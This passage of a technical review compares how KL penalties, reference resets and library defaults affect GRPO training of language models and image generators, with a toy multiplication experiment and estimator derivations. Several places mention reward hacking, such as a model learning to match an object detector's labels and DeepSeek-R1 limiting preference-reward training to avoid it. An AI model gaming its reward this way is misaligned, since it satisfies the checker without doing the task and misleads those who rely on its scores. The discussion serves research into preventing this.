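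Other work changes what the penalty applies to, much as NormGuard and GARDO do for images. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the KL term, despite its title, but weights each token's penalty by the model's certainty raised to a large power. Tokens where the model is unsure, which are often the ones that decide the answer, then get almost no penalty. On an arithmetic task, powers from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the ordinary penalty, though with wide error margins over nine seeds, and a power of 10,000 did far worse. A token with 99.9% certainty keeps 61% of its penalty at a power of 500 and almost none at 10,000, so performance probably collapsed once nearly all tokens had lost their penalty. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* moves the penalty from the model's answers to the queries and reports an average gain of 15.9% over GRPO, while the divergence of the answers rose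 from 0.06 to 0.10. Its GRPO baseline used only the default penalty weight, so a weaker ordinary penalty might have closed some of the gap.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs on a 120-billion-parameter model with no KL penalty. Three of them instead penalize specific faults, such as overlong answers or too much reasoning in one turn. Someone has to notice a fault before they can add a penalty for it.

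### What the libraries do by default

Most people encounter this choice as a default in someone else's code. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation for TRL 0.22.1 lists a default of 0 for β, the KL coefficient. It says several studies have shown that the KL term isn't essential, and names DAPO among the papers that made leaving it out common practice. DAPO argues for omitting the term but doesn't test the effect of doing so.

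TRL makes one update per batch by default, so its clipped objective reduces to the unclipped one. It logs the divergence from the reference model only when β is above zero. Someone who accepts the defaults therefore trains with neither clipping nor a penalty, and the logs don't show how far the model has drifted.

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, written for the company's Tinker training service, also gives a default β of 0 and a useful range of 0.01 to 0.1, but it recommends starting at 0.05. It warns that training without the penalty can lead to reward hacking, loss of general ability and repetitive output. Tinker doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so its β values aren't directly comparable to DeepSeekMath's. If half the answers in a group earn 1 and half earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a β of 0.05 in Tinker is equivalent to 0.1 in DeepSeekMath.

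### A toy model where the penalty costs accuracy

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, built a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplies two numbers from 2 to 9 (64 questions) and answers with one of the 100 two-digit strings. For each question, the checker accepts the correct product and one designated wrong string. Before reinforcement learning, the model is right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers are wrong. The experiment varies how many questions share the same wrong string.

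When a different wrong string was accepted for each question, training without a KL penalty reduced the wrong share of accepted answers to about 2.5%. This happened because the 64 questions share one network, so rejecting a string on the other 63 questions also made it less likely on the one where it was accepted. Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 kept the wrong share at its starting value and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

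The ideal optimum described earlier explains why. A penalised model keeps the base model's relative frequencies among answers with equal rewards, and the checker rewards the right product and the wrong string equally. With 13% of accepted answers wrong, accuracy can't exceed about 0.87, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop. The rest comes from answers that the checker rejects. At β = 0.3, the optimum multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28, which is too little on questions the base model nearly always gets wrong. At β = 0.04 the factor would be about 70 billion, so a weak penalty would reduce accuracy less than the very strong one measured here.

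The result reverses when all 64 questions accept the same wrong string, because no question then lowers that string's probability. With sampled GRPO and no penalty, the wrong share of accepted answers rose by 66 percentage points, to nearly 80%. The penalised optimum would have kept it at 13%. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without the penalty.

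GenEval looks more like this second case. A plain pale background is acceptable for every GenEval prompt, and Zhang and Liu found that background in every image from the KL-free checkpoint. The toy result with β = 0.3 comes from the opposite end of the experiment. Li and colleagues used a tiny model and call their interpretation of larger language models a hypothesis, so applying the idea to image generators is a further guess.

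### What the reward leaves unscored

A reasoning reward depends on the final answer and sometimes the format, but not on the content of the thousands of tokens before the answer. GenEval's reward also covers only a small part of the output. But a reasoning model uses the uncovered tokens to produce its answer, so if they turned into gibberish, most answers would be wrong and the reward would fall. An image can lose its texture and background and still pass GenEval. Viewers also look at the whole image, while many users of a reasoning model read only the answer.

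This protection has gaps. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought and was hard to read, although it still solved the problems. Its loss included a KL penalty of 0.001, so the penalty was too weak, or its reference moved too often, to prevent this. For the next model, *DeepSeek-R1* added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced accuracy. DanceGRPO's CLIP score is a similar fix. Adding a distortion score to the reward could help preserve texture, but the score would then no longer be an independent check. Variety needs a different fix because it is a property of a group of images.

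Language-model researchers worry more about learned reward models than about rule-based rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its second stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The image results in Flow-GRPO showed the reverse pattern. The KL-free run on GenEval, a rule-based reward, lost the most image quality, while the runs on PickScore, a learned reward that responds to the whole picture, lost almost none. The language-model precedent therefore doesn't carry over to images just because a reward can be checked by rule.

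GenEval's scoring rule is also less reliable than the ones used for mathematics. *DAPO* rewrote its problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can compare exactly. GenEval relies on an object detector, itself a trained network, and in the "purple bear" result a model learned to match the detector's labels.

### Two penalties with one name

Flow-GRPO has an exact formula for the divergence, whereas language-model GRPO estimates it from the tokens the model happened to write. If $q$ is the base model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's, *DeepSeekMath* uses

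$$q-\log q-1$$

Suppose there are two possible tokens. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the trained model gives each 0.5. The estimate is 0.81 if the trained model samples the first token and 0.21 if it samples the second. The average, 0.51, is the true divergence, but any single token gives a noisy estimate.

The estimate also pulls the model in a slightly unexpected direction. Training treats the written tokens as fixed, so on the first update of a round the average gradient is

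$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. The swapped divergence becomes very large when the trained model stops using a token that the base model uses often, so it discourages the trained model from dropping such tokens. Swapping makes no difference for Gaussians of equal width, so it gives an image generator no extra protection against losing options.

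When a language model loses variety, it can put nearly all its probability on one token, which lowers the entropy of its choices (a measure of how spread out they are). Researchers can see this by plotting entropy during training. *DAPO* reports groups in which the answers had become nearly identical, and raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. In a flow sampler, the noise in each step has a fixed width, so the entropy of each step never changes, and images become alike because the centres of the steps move together. Raising the upper clipping limit would do little there, since hardly any image reaches it in Flow-GRPO.

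### How far the model must go, and from where

Stable Diffusion 3.5 already makes good pictures but needs to improve its counting and spelling. It is therefore closer to NVIDIA's starting model, which could already reason, than to the raw pretrained model in DAPO. On GenEval, Flow-GRPO also scored as high with the KL penalty as without it. The strongest reason for dropping the penalty in language models, that it keeps the model from moving far enough from its starting point to score well, therefore doesn't apply here.

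The main compromise in language models is to keep the KL penalty but update the reference model during training, and some evidence supports this even with learned rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference beat both a fixed penalty and one that weakened over time. It suggests that each reset keeps the model near a region where the reward model is still reliable, which weakening the penalty doesn't do.

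*Think over Trajectories* (2026) found the opposite for a video generator trained to draw a person's route from mobile-phone signal data. Without a KL term, the drawings deteriorated quickly. Penalising distance from the previous policy could make the damage worse, because that reference drifted along with the model. Using the model from before reinforcement learning as a fixed reference kept the drawings usable.

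The task is narrow. A reference that follows the previous policy also changes far more often than R1-Zero's, which changed every 400 updates. GARDO resets its reference at least every 100 gradient steps and still kept most of its image quality, though it also used two extra scorers to flag suspicious images. For image generators, the interval between resets may matter as much as β.
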